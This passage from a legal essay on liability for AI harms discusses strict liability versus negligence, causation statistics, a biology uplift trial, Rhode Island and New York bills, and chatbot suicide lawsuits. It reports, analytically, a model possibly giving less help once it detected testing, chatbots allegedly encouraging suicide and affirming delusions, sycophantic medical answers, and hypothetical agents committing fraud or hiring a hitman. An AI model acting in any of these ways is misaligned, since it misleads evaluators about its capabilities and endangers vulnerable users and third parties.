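### Coding tutors and bulk e-mail

Ramakrishnan uses two examples to argue against strict liability for all misuse. In one, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into databases and empties somebody's cryptocurrency wallet. In the other, a model makes sending e-mail so easy that a criminal's malware reaches many more computers. A general rule of strict liability would make both developers pay, a result he expects virtually all courts to reject.

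He argues in part that an insurer would struggle to price the risk of misuse for a general-purpose model. Unlike the developer of a model that only reads X-rays, its developer cannot list most of the ways someone might misuse it. Courts have given a similar reason for refusing to hold makers of sound component parts strictly liable when another manufacturer uses the parts in a defective product.

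Ramakrishnan would leave misuse cases to negligence law, where a judge can limit the developer's duty in some situations and enforce it in others. Some people in the industry seem to think that developers of general-purpose models should never be liable for misuse, which he calls "doctrinally and normatively indefensible".

Even Weil makes an exception for much misuse. He explains in *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview with Nathan Labenz on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that when people misuse a capability, its benefits and risks are often "pretty tightly coupled." A developer can try to stop a model from running scams on its own initiative without taking anything useful from customers. But the programming lessons that helped the thief also help everyone else, and a developer that had to pay for every theft might stop offering them.

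Weil would therefore begin with negligence. If a reasonable precaution would have prevented the misuse, the developer should pay. Otherwise, he would apply strict liability only if the capability's risks to outsiders exceed its benefits to them. Under the harm-within-the-risk limit, he says, misuse belongs to the abnormal danger of frontier AI only when the social benefits are too small to justify it.

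That makes the classification of a harm depend on a cost-benefit estimate, which is not how section 519(2) works. A neighbour's cracked foundation is characteristic of blasting whether or not the new road was worth building. Weil's comparison makes more sense one step earlier, in deciding whether releasing a particular kind of model is abnormally dangerous. Once a court has decided that, it could sort the harms without weighing benefits again.

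Labenz was less willing to excuse the companies. He had cloned the voices of Taylor Swift, Donald Trump and Joe Biden on several commercial platforms, and had the imitation Swift make phone calls asking for food bank donations. He argued that the company providing the calling service should bear some of the cost of scams, because real scammers are often abroad or have no money. This is a good reason to make sure that victims can sue careless companies, but a weaker one for strict liability, since burglars often have no money either and crowbar manufacturers don't have to pay for burglaries. Weil thinks negligence works well for companies that build such services, since they do normal software development and can be expected to install filters.

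A safeguard can interfere with useful work even if it adds little to computing costs. Labenz tried to use an Anthropic model to evaluate charities, but a safeguard against biological misuse kept cutting off its answers about groups that prepare for biological threats. He recalls that the safeguard added only a single-digit percentage to computing costs.

Being strict about misalignment and lenient about misuse also carries a risk. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, point out that people can use a powerful AI system to carry out a harmful plan only if it reliably does what they want. They argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with its users' aims plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They are writing about future AI that surpasses people at virtually every intellectual task, but they suggest that today's systems may involve a milder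 version of this tradeoff.

A developer that was strictly liable only for misalignment would have an incentive to make its model more obedient, even to users with bad intentions. The threat of negligence suits over misuse would offset some of that incentive. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also think that, in principle, some approaches to alignment would not increase misuse, so a developer would not always have to choose between reducing misalignment and reducing misuse.

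### Strict liability for dangerous capabilities only

A possible compromise, which Ramakrishnan considers but rejects, is to apply strict liability only to harms that result from the capabilities that make a model's release abnormally dangerous. He says that autonomously designing or synthesising new pathogens would count, but sending e-mail efficiently would not. Teaching someone to program presumably would not count either. Negligence law would continue to cover most misuse. Courts would still face the objection about sellers of dangerous things, though a legislature could override it.

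The harm-within-the-risk limit would apply to the dangerous capability, not to the model as a whole. Suppose a swindler writes fraudulent e-mails with a model that could also design a pathogen. The dangerous capability played no part in the fraud, so the victims would have to prove negligence, like the pedestrian run over by the explosives truck.

Ramakrishnan's main conceptual objection is that nobody can say clearly where dangerous capabilities begin. He compares three:

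- carrying out a long attack on critical infrastructure without human direction, with the potential to cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage;
- finding security flaws in sophisticated code;
- finding security flaws in simple code.

Even if the first is abnormally dangerous, he sees no obvious way to classify the other two. They differ in how much harm a developer can expect, and the more harm it can expect, the stronger its reasons for releasing the model must be. He argues that negligence law already weighs expected harm against such reasons, and does so more openly.

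He adds that a dangerous capability may be worth releasing. A model that finds software flaws helps attackers, but it also helps the people who fix those flaws. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote in 2024 that security specialists generally think open security tools do more good for defenders than harm through misuse. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether the same will be true of AI.

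The best reply is to accept that the capabilities differ only in degree. Strict liability has always relied on such differences. A warehouse full of dynamite differs only in degree from a cupboard containing a few fireworks, but a court can still treat the warehouse as abnormally dangerous. The Third Restatement requires a "highly significant" risk, which is also a matter of degree.

In a negligence case, a jury decides after the harm whether one developer's decision was reasonable. Under a rule for dangerous capabilities, a legislature could decide in advance which capabilities count as dangerous, and a developer could test for them before release. The legislature would weigh the same risks and benefits as a jury, but only once for each capability.

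A legislature could also draw the line by what a model lets people do that they could not do before. Programs have long scanned simple code for common flaws, so a model that does the same adds little, while one that can attack a power grid from start to finish for an unskilled user adds a great deal. Finding flaws in sophisticated code is harder to classify, because experts could already do it, though much more slowly, and defenders need the same skill. The legislature could leave harms from that capability to negligence law.

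This doesn't fully answer Ramakrishnan. Attackers may combine a listed capability with an unlisted one, and lawyers would argue about which one caused the damage. The rule would work better for biology than for computer security, because few people outside specialised laboratories need to design a pathogen, while thousands of people look for security flaws as part of their jobs.

### How much the model added

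Marginal risk is the probability of harm with the model minus the probability with the best alternative, such as a search engine, a textbook or another company's model. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an open model adds very little risk if it only reproduces capabilities that are already cheap and easy to get. Some statutes similarly exclude information that was already public.

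Suppose 1,000 people attempt the same kind of attack. Of these, 20 would succeed using the best alternative to the model, and 30 would succeed using the model. The probability of success rises from 2% to 3%, so the marginal risk is one percentage point. The risk ratio, usually written RR, is 3% divided by 2%, or 1.5.

Ten of the 30 successful attacks would not have happened without the model, but the figures do not show which ten. Without other information about a particular attack, the chance that it depended on the model is 10 out of 30, or one third. This is the probability of causation, and its general formula is (RR − 1)/RR. The table applies it to three ratios, again assuming 20 successes without the model.

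| RR | Successes with the model | Extra successes | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 30 | 10 | 33% |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 67% |

A plaintiff in a civil case normally has to prove that causation is more likely than not, which means a probability above 50%. The formula gives more than 50% only when RR is greater than 2, so courts in cases about drugs and toxic chemicals often look for studies showing that exposure at least doubled the risk. At exactly 2 the probability is 50%, and the plaintiff would need more evidence. The plaintiff has the same burden under strict liability.

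The formula counts only additional successes, so it leaves out cases where a model helps a capable attacker work faster or hurt more people. It also matters less when there is direct evidence of how much the model helped. Records from a hosted model might show that a novice was stuck for weeks until the model solved the problem, or that the novice asked only for information found in any textbook.

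Open models usually leave the developer with no such records. Ramakrishnan points out that the victims of a cyberattack may be unable to prove which open model the attacker used. That gives a developer a reason to choose open release, the riskier form. Under negligence, the risk that a jury will find the open release careless helps offset this incentive, but under strict liability the developer doesn't face that risk.

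A harm can also have a high marginal risk and a low RR, or the reverse. If swindlers cheat 1,000 people a year with older software and 1,200 with a new model, the model has added 200 victims, but RR is only 1.2 and the probability of causation is about 17%, so no victim could prove causation from these figures alone. If a model raises the chance of a biological attack from one in a million to five in a million, the marginal risk is only four in a million, but RR is 5 and the probability of causation is 80%. In the swindling case, a court could award each of the 1,200 victims one sixth of their loss, which would make the developer pay for 200 victims in total. Some courts already award proportional damages when a doctor's mistake reduces a patient's chance of recovery, but this is not the usual rule.

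### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of how much AI models help novices in a biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet without AI. Participants worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together imitated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

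The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI greatly reducing the success rate, not changing it, or more than doubling it.

So few people finished that the trial provided little evidence about the central tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

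They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial. The model estimated an RR of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also got further through the work, and they reached each of 21 of the 22 tracked steps at a higher rate than people without it. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

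An RR of 1.42 corresponds to a probability of causation of about 30%. The top of the interval, 2.62, corresponds to about 62%. The bottom is below 1, which would mean that AI did not help. A plaintiff relying only on this trial would therefore probably lose, but a developer could not use it to prove that its model made no difference.

Neither side could apply the figures directly to a real attack. The researchers supplied the laboratory, did not make participants obtain materials, and had them do the tasks separately instead of as one project, which may have made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and a determined attacker could learn more. The models ran without the safety filters that ordinary customers encounter. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models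 could do.

### Better models and more alternatives

The newest models in the trial date from August 2025, and later ones are much more capable. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models could give such help.

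There is still no good estimate of how much help that is. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) collects estimates of biological uplift, the improvement in people's performance when they use a model, across several model generations. The estimates rise towards a doubling of performance, then dip with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They come from small samples and have no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the dip could be chance. The dip might also have occurred because the model detected that it was being tested and gave less help than it could. A court requiring an RR above 2 could not rely on these figures, but they are a reason not to treat the 2025 trial as conclusive.

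The evidence on computer security is stronger. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that AI models could find and exploit software flaws better than "all but the most skilled humans", and that one of its newest models had found thousands of serious flaws. OpenAI's warning about its Astra model followed in August. An AI agent can carry out much of a computer attack itself, whereas a novice in biology still has to work with cells and equipment. If an unskilled person would almost certainly have failed alone, RR is very large and causation is easy to prove.

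AI can change the risk from attackers in different ways. A bulk-mail tool mainly affects how often people attack, whereas a model that finds unknown flaws can make each attack more likely to succeed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) divides risk into the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, how likely an attack is to succeed and how much damage it does. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares the total risk with and without AI in several scenarios and finds that none of these factors is consistently the most important. In some cases, AI was expected to slow the attacker down.

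As models improve, the probability of harm with the newest one rises. As similar models spread, so does the probability of harm without it. The answer therefore depends on which alternative a court uses for comparison. In this invented example, a novice has a 4% chance of success with a new model:

| Alternative | Chance of success with the alternative | RR | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
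| Internet without AI | 1% | 4 | 75% |
| An older, free model | 2% | 2 | 50% |
| A rival's equally capable model | 4% | 1 | 0% |

Published methods use different baselines. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* compares attackers who use AI with those who use little or none. OpenAI's "net new" criterion uses older tools as its baseline, such as those available in 2021. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* compares an open model with existing tools and proprietary models, which helps a developer decide whether to publish another open model.

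In a lawsuit, the last row would produce an unfair result. If five companies released equally dangerous models, each could argue that the attacker would otherwise have used one of the other four, and the victim would recover nothing. Courts have long rejected this kind of argument when two people carelessly start fires that merge and burn down a house. A court should likewise ignore any alternative whose release would itself lead to strict liability. An ordinary textbook or a harmless older model would still count as an alternative.

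A comparison made on the day of release can also soon be out of date, because users may learn to get around the safeguards or remove them by fine-tuning. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends setting out in advance which events should trigger a new comparison. For liability, it would make sense to judge whether the release was abnormally dangerous by what was available when the model was released, and causation by what the attacker could have used at the time of the attack.

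Weil suggested a similar comparison to Labenz for harms that involve several companies. He proposed looking for the company whose contribution made the world riskier, not one that supplied something anyone could buy off the shelf. In a voice-cloning scam, the company that added the risk could be the developer of the voice model or the one that connected it to the telephone network. With a hosted model, the companies can share the liability by contract, but the developer of an open model usually has no contract with the people who build on it.

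### The biological weapon and the fraudulent e-mail

Example (b) should count as a characteristic harm if the model's dangerous biological capability contributed to it. The Future of Life Institute reaches the same result but overstates the case when it writes that mass harm from a bioweapon is "exactly the kind of risk" the law has always treated as abnormally dangerous. The drafters of section 522 deliberately left open what happens when somebody intends the harm.

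If a novice deliberately attacks people with a pathogen made on a model's advice, the harm should still count as a characteristic risk of training the model. Dynamite can explode without anyone intending harm, but advice on making a pathogen is dangerous mainly because someone may follow it. If a legislature made developers strictly liable for this capability but excluded deliberate attacks, it would exclude most of the danger that led it to act.

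As described, though, the example gives nobody a claim yet, because tort law requires an injury and the novice has only made progress. If the pathogen later made people ill, they would still have to prove that the model had made a difference. The statistics alone would probably not be enough for a model from mid-2025, while the developer's records could decide the case for one from late 2026. If the pathogen failed to spread and only a few people fell ill, this would be the kind of near miss for which Weil would add punitive damages.

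Example (e) falls outside strict liability because writing and sending e-mail is a generally useful capability, swindlers had other ways to do it, and the model mostly added speed and volume. Under the Third Restatement, a strict liability claim would also fail because the victims lost only money. They could still sue for negligence, for example if the developer had ignored repeated reports that one customer was sending thousands of fraudulent messages, although the rules on purely financial loss might limit what they recovered.

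The result could change if the e-mails carried malware that the model wrote and the malware shut down hospital equipment. The patients' claim would then depend on the model's ability to attack computers, and it would not matter that the attack arrived by e-mail.

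## Separating a model's misconduct from ordinary failure

Nobody intends harm when a chatbot encourages a user's suicide, as in example (c), or when a model gives a wrong diagnosis, as in example (d). A rule that made developers strictly liable for the first but not the second would have to be based on how the models behaved. Intuitively, the chatbot did something wrong, while the diagnostic model only failed at its task. Safety researchers draw roughly this distinction between misalignment and mistakes. Legislators in Rhode Island and New York have tried to write it into law by comparing the model with a person. Their bills would make a developer liable, without proof of carelessness, when its model does something for which a person could be sued or prosecuted.

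### Rhode Island's H 8052

The broadest of these bills is H 8052, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure*, which Representative Lauren Carson and three colleagues introduced in February 2026. Its main clause covers anyone who trains or fine-tunes an AI system of any size. These developers are liable, "regardless of the degree of care they exercised", for every injury the system causes through conduct that, "if undertaken by an adult human of sound mind", would be negligence, a crime or an intentional tort (a civil wrong such as battery or fraud). Only defamation claims are excluded.

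A court applying this clause would look only at what the system did, whereas under section 519(2) it would have to decide what makes AI dangerous. Example (f) would still fall outside the clause because a person drove the lorry.

Many torts and crimes depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended, so the bill has the jury imagine a person who did similar things in similar circumstances. If that person would probably have had the required state of mind, the jury presumes that the AI system had it too. The presumption stands unless the developer presents evidence that persuades the jury it is false. The developer may not argue that AI systems cannot have mental states.

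TechNet (2026), a trade group for technology companies, called this an "unworkable legal fiction" in a letter to the House Judiciary Committee, arguing that AI systems produce outputs from statistical patterns and have no intentions. Ramakrishnan opposes most strict liability for AI but thinks this objection is unfounded. He argues that a system that pursues goals and chooses means to reach them has intentions in the sense the law requires, whether or not it is conscious. His argument is convincing for his example of an agent that hires a hitman, but less so for a model that answers in one step with no visible reasoning.

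The next clause protects the developer if a user, or an intermediary that fine-tuned or otherwise modified the system, intended the system's conduct or caused it through negligence. This excludes the weapon in example (b) and the fraudulent e-mail in example (e), since the novice and the swindler got the help they wanted. The clause also departs from section 522 of the Second Restatement, under which another person's negligence is no defence.

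Finally, H 8052 gives the developer two defences. It avoids liability if it proves that the model met the standard of care for humans who perform the same function. It also avoids liability if it proves a "capabilities failure", meaning that the model fell short of what its user intended or could reasonably expect, but did nothing that would be negligent, tortious or criminal in a human.

The second defence is redundant against a strict liability claim, because a plaintiff who has proved that the conduct would be wrongful in a human has already disproved a capabilities failure. But the bill calls each defence "absolute" and extends it to claims under the common law and existing statutes. Suppose a company skips its medical safety tests, and its model then makes an error that a careful doctor might also have made. Today the patient's family can sue the company for negligence, but under H 8052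 they would lose, even though the bill is meant to help injured people.

The defences apply to a "covered model", a term the bill never defines. The term comes from an earlier bill, where it meant a very large model, so a court would have to guess whether the developer of a small model could use the defences.

### The earlier bills

The earlier bill is H 5224, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), which Carson and two colleagues introduced in January 2025. In June of that year, Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) in almost the same words. The main clause and the presumption about mental state are nearly identical in all three bills, but other provisions differ:

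| | H 5224 (2025) | New York (2025) | H 8052 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations costing over $100 million, plus most modified copies | Same threshold, with no provision for modified copies | Any AI system |
| Who can recover | People who were not users | People who were not users | Anyone injured |
| Developer escapes if a user or intermediary | Intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it | Intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it | Intended the conduct or caused it through negligence |
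| Claims that the defences defeat | Strict liability only | Strict liability only | All claims |
| Status | Did not pass | In committee | Did not pass |

The third row matters when, for example, a business owner knows that AI agents sometimes delete files and takes sensible precautions, but the owner's agent wipes a supplier's records anyway. The owner could have anticipated this, so the developer would not be strictly liable under H 5224. The owner was not careless either, so the supplier might recover from nobody. H 8052 closes that gap. It also matches what the sponsors had promised a year earlier. The Rhode Island General Assembly's press release *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025) described a bill about "accidental harms" that would spare developers when a user had been malicious or negligent. The 2025 text spared them in more cases than that.

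None of the bills has become law. FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025) records that a Rhode Island committee held the Senate version of H 5224 for further study in March 2025. BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026) shows that a House committee recommended holding H 8052 for further study on 26 March 2026. Castro (2026), in *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI*, lists a House bill for people injured by AI among the bills that failed that year. The legislature did pass a narrower law requiring companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025) lists no action on the New York bill after its referral to the Assembly's science and technology committee on 7 January 2026.

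Groups outside the AI industry objected to extending H 8052 to every AI system. PRA Group complained in its *Memorandum in Opposition to Rhode Island HB 8052* (2026) that the bill would reach companies that were probably not its targets. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) argued that businesses that use a model are better placed to manage its risks than a developer who may never see how they use it. (Its letter described the bill as covering only non-users, which had been true of the 2025 version.) The coalition is right about risks that depend on the setting, such as those of using a general chatbot in a clinic. But a business that buys a model did not give it a tendency to deceive or to encourage self-harm, and can do little to train it out.

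### The suicide and the diagnosis under the bills

The user's family in example (c) would probably get nothing from H 5224 or the New York bill, because the person who died was a user. They might argue that their own loss is an injury to non-users, but courts often allow a wrongful death claim only if the person who died would have had a claim.

Plaintiffs suing over a chatbot that encouraged a user's suicide would have a good case under H 8052. Deliberately encouraging a suicide is a crime in California, for example, and the bill would presume intent because a person who typed the same messages would normally have meant them. The developer could reply that the model took the conversation for fiction. If the user had told it so, the developer could also invoke the exception for users, because someone who tricks a chatbot into talking about suicide has arguably intended its conduct. That exception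 comes from an earlier bill that never let users sue, and it works badly when the user is the victim.

It is also awkward when a user in a similar state of mind harms someone else. One of the suits Ramakrishnan cites involves allegations similar to his hypothetical, in which a chatbot confirms a psychotic man's belief that his mother is plotting to kill him and the man then kills her. The mother was not a user, so all three bills could cover her death. The son intended the killing, but the exception concerns the chatbot's conduct. Under H 5224, a court would have to decide whether a man who had lost touch with reality could "reasonably" have anticipated that the chatbot would agree with him.

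The diagnosis in example (d) is harder to classify. Tort law holds people to the skill that their task requires, so a doctor who misses an obvious heart attack is negligent even if she did her best. Similarly, if a competent doctor would have avoided the model's error, the developer would be liable under H 8052 regardless of the model's capabilities. The "capabilities failure" defence therefore covers only errors that a careful doctor could also have made. The diagnosis in example (d) was plausible, so it would probably qualify.

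H 5224 would exclude the diagnosis in nearly every case. A patient who asked the model was a user. If a doctor asked it instead, the patient was not a user, but any doctor could reasonably anticipate that a model will sometimes be wrong.

Patients have begun to bring such claims under existing law. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a suit by a man who alleges that inaccurate advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers the case of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly designed a schedule for tapering off her anti-seizure medication. Her parents allege that ChatGPT was effectively practicing medicine without a license.

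H 8052 doesn't settle whether, for that allegation, a jury should imagine the "adult human of sound mind" as a layperson or a licensed doctor. Practicing medicine without a license is a crime for a human, and no AI model has a license. If the imagined human is a layperson, almost any tailored medical advice could count as criminal conduct, and the developer would lose the capabilities-failure defence and have to prove instead that the model had met a doctor's standard of care. If the imagined human is a licensed doctor, reasonable errors remain outside the bill.

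### Ramakrishnan's malfunction proposal

Ramakrishnan would use the same comparison with human wrongdoing but keep negligence as the basis of liability. A plaintiff normally has to produce some evidence that the defendant was careless before a jury may decide the case. He proposes that when a model's behavior closely resembles a serious crime or intentional tort by a human, the behavior itself should be enough evidence. He would also consider extending this to a model that violates a clear expectation of safety. The jury could then find for the plaintiff but would not have to, and the developer could still win by showing it had been careful. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it was not negligent.

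The proposal resembles *res ipsa loquitur* and a similar rule for products that plainly malfunction. Ramakrishnan reasons that if a chatbot urges a user towards suicide, that is strong evidence that the developer either omitted a precaution that would have revealed the danger or knew of the danger and released the model anyway.

That inference is sound for failures that developers already know about, and encouragement of suicide is now one of them. It is weaker for behavior that nobody has seen before. If Weil is right that current science cannot predict or prevent some failures, a jury may learn little from even very bad behavior about how careful the developer was. The two approaches lead to different results in exactly those cases. If a developer proves it took every reasonable precaution, the victim bears the loss under Ramakrishnan's proposal, but the developer pays under H 8052.

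One objection to Ramakrishnan's proposal is that plaintiffs would investigate less. Negligence suits can reveal a company's internal warnings and rushed decisions, because plaintiffs need that evidence to win. Ramakrishnan answers that it would be unfair to make people with good claims pay for investigations that benefit everyone else. He also expects plaintiffs to keep looking for such evidence, because proof of egregious conduct can increase damages.

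The rule would only help plaintiffs prove that a developer breached a duty, and sometimes the developer doesn't owe one. Suppose an AI sales agent defrauds a customer to keep its user's business profitable. The customer has lost only money, and negligence law usually imposes no duty to avoid causing purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan compares this to a parrot that escapes from a famous stock trader and repeats what sound like market tips. Anyone who loses money by following them has no claim against the trader, and existing law treats the fraudulent agent's developer the same way.

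He therefore proposes that courts recognize a duty to take care not to release agents whose behavior would be an intentional tort or crime if a human did it. A general duty to avoid emotional harm would be too broad, since it might let people sue when a company retires a chatbot they are attached to. A duty based on specific torts would cover the fraud but not the retirement. H 8052 might also cover the fraud, because it applies to "all injuries". The other two bills require harm that would count in an ordinary negligence claim, which a court could interpret as excluding financial loss.

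### What families plead now

With none of these rules in force, the suits over chatbots rely mainly on products liability and negligence. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over her teenage son's suicide. The judge treated the chatbot as a product, let most of the family's claims proceed, and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). But the judge decided only whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim, and the case settled in January 2026 before a jury could decide whether they were true.

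Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT isolated him from his family and became his "suicide coach", but also that people at OpenAI were careless. According to Ramakrishnan's summary of the complaint, Sam Altman brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, and the company cut months of planned safety tests to a week. If the Raines can prove this, they won't need a presumption about the chatbot's state of mind.

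*Raine v. OpenAI* is one of about a dozen suits in a joint proceeding in San Francisco called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) explains that the judge coordinated the suits because they share evidence and legal issues, and that coordination does not decide liability. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the suits share the allegation that ChatGPT was an unreasonably dangerous product that reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more suits in the same court, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

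Some of these plaintiffs already use the comparison with human conduct. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* lists four suits that plead negligence per se, a rule under which breaking a safety law can itself establish negligence. All four cite California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. The suit over the death of Zane Shamblin also cites the law against manslaughter. A court would still have to decide whether a company can commit these crimes through its software.

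Product liability law works well for these families because they can focus on the chatbot's design and the company's warnings without first finding the employee who made a bad decision. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) treats the Shamblin suit as a guide to these theories. ChatGPT also reaches its users through ordinary commercial distribution, so the limits that would block a product claim over a stolen or unreleased model do not apply. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would be a poor alternative, since section 24(a) of the Third Restatement might bar users who sought a benefit from the chatbot. A product claim also does not require separating misconduct from failure, because a dangerously defective design is enough whether the chatbot was manipulative or merely inept.

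In October 2026, OpenAI argued in three federal suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, as Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports. If that argument succeeds, those plaintiffs would have to rely on claims other than product liability, such as negligence. Some states may settle the question by statute. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes bills in Illinois, New York and elsewhere that would apply product liability to AI systems.

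In April 2026, the judge in another federal case, over a man who killed his mother and then himself, refused to dismiss the suit or pause it while the California cases continue. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the judge saw differences between the harms alleged, including violence against a third party and suicide. Like the coordination order, this ruling does not decide whether ChatGPT caused a death.

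The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI and Altman on 1 June, pleads deceptive trade practices and public nuisance and makes no claim under product law. It alleges both misconduct and ordinary failure. It accuses ChatGPT of encouraging vulnerable people into suicide, and also of being "shockingly unreliable", citing a study in which AI assistants made errors in about 45% of answers about the news. Both allegations support the deception claim, because the state argues that OpenAI advertised the product as safe and trustworthy.

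A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month, the attorney general asked for an order barring OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*).

### One answer with two possible causes

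Suppose a patient tells a model about his chest pain and says he hopes it is only indigestion. The model agrees, and he dies of a heart attack. His symptoms were ambiguous enough that a careful doctor might have made the same mistake. The model may have been unable to tell the two conditions apart, or it may have learned in training to prefer agreeable answers, and the patient would see the same reply either way. A doctor who suspected a heart attack and kept quiet would be negligent, unlike one who made an honest mistake.

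This problem is limited, because under H 8052 the cause of an error matters only if a careful human could have made the same error. The developer is liable for cruder errors whatever their cause. For errors a careful human could have made, though, the presumption about mental state is little help to the family, because a jury that read the conversation would probably assume that a person who gave this answer believed it.

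The family could test the model themselves by submitting the same symptoms 100 times in neutral words and 100 times with the hopeful remark. If the model missed the heart attack in 10 of the neutral versions and 60 of the hopeful ones, a lack of knowledge could not explain most of the errors. But this test works only while the developer still offers that version, and companies retire old versions. The training data, the raters' scores and the internal test results would be better evidence, and the developer has all of them.

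Even with the records, the family would need an expert to explain them. Ramakrishnan points out that many outside specialists used to work for the leading developers, may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to models. This is one reason he would let a jury decide without further proof of carelessness. His proposal works less well here than in the suicide case because a plausible diagnosis doesn't look like a crime or an obvious malfunction.

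H 8052 makes the developer prove a capabilities failure, which is sensible because the developer has the evidence. But the family must first prove that the model's conduct would be wrongful in a human, which in this case means proving what caused the harmful answer. A legislature could instead presume that a harmful answer was misconduct unless the developer proved an honest error. Developers would then also pay for errors that nobody can explain, and there could be many.

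### When no human does the same job

Comparing a model with a person is easiest when a person could have done the same thing. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI assistant that runs an entire house, malfunctions and burns it down. No human job is similar enough to provide a standard of care. TechNet makes a similar objection to H 8052, arguing that no established human standard covers everything a general-purpose model can do.

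Where a human job does exist, a court could compare error rates, but the result depends on how broadly it describes the job. In this invented example, doctors and a model each diagnose 1,000 patients, and the table counts only the doctors' non-negligent errors:

| Patients | Missed by doctors | Missed by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 900 with common illnesses | 45 (5%) | 9 (1%) |
| 100 with a rare illness | 10 (10%) | 30 (30%) |
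| All 1,000 | 55 (5.5%) | 39 (3.9%) |

The model does better than the doctors at diagnosis overall, but it misses three times as many patients with the rare illness as they do. H 8052 refers only to "the same function", so here too the lawyers would argue about whether that function is diagnosis in general or diagnosis of the rare illness.

Ramakrishnan adds that the comparison becomes circular once doctors themselves rely on the model. If nearly every competent doctor uses it, the profession makes the same errors as the model, so the model can never fall below the human standard.

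He raises these problems against proposals to hold developers liable for their models' torts, as employers are for those of their employees, but the problems also apply to the bills. In one of his cases, a user asks whether a mushroom is edible, and the model wrongly says yes. If the model made up the answer, it resembles a professional who invents facts. If it took the answer from a database that its developer carelessly chose and supplied, the model may have behaved reasonably in relying on it. Under H 8052 the developer could then claim an absolute defence, and the poisoned user would lose even an ordinary negligence claim.

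A similar case bears on example (c). A user shows signs of being suicidal while talking to one of a company's models, then returns a week later and asks a different model about tall buildings nearby. The second model has no information about the first conversation, so a person in its position would have done nothing wrong. Ramakrishnan argues that the important question is whether the company should have passed the warning on, and that comparing one model with one person leaves this question out.

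An alternative standard is to judge a model by expectations of safety, which requires no human equivalent. Nobody expects a household assistant to burn down the house, so under Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule the owner could reach a jury without comparing the assistant to a human. But this standard doesn't separate misconduct from failure, because the fire would violate the same expectation whether the assistant started it in pursuit of some goal of its own or because it misread a thermostat.

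## Writing the boundary into statutes

Lawmakers and campaigners have mostly sorted the harms of frontier AI without comparing a model to a person. Some of their texts use a severity threshold, which sorts harms by size. Others list the things a model might do to cause the harm. The European Union's definition depends on the capabilities of the most advanced models. Most of these texts require developers to plan for disasters and report incidents, and few decide who pays for an injury. A definition written for planning and reporting can give strange results in a lawsuit.

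### Size: the ARCH Act

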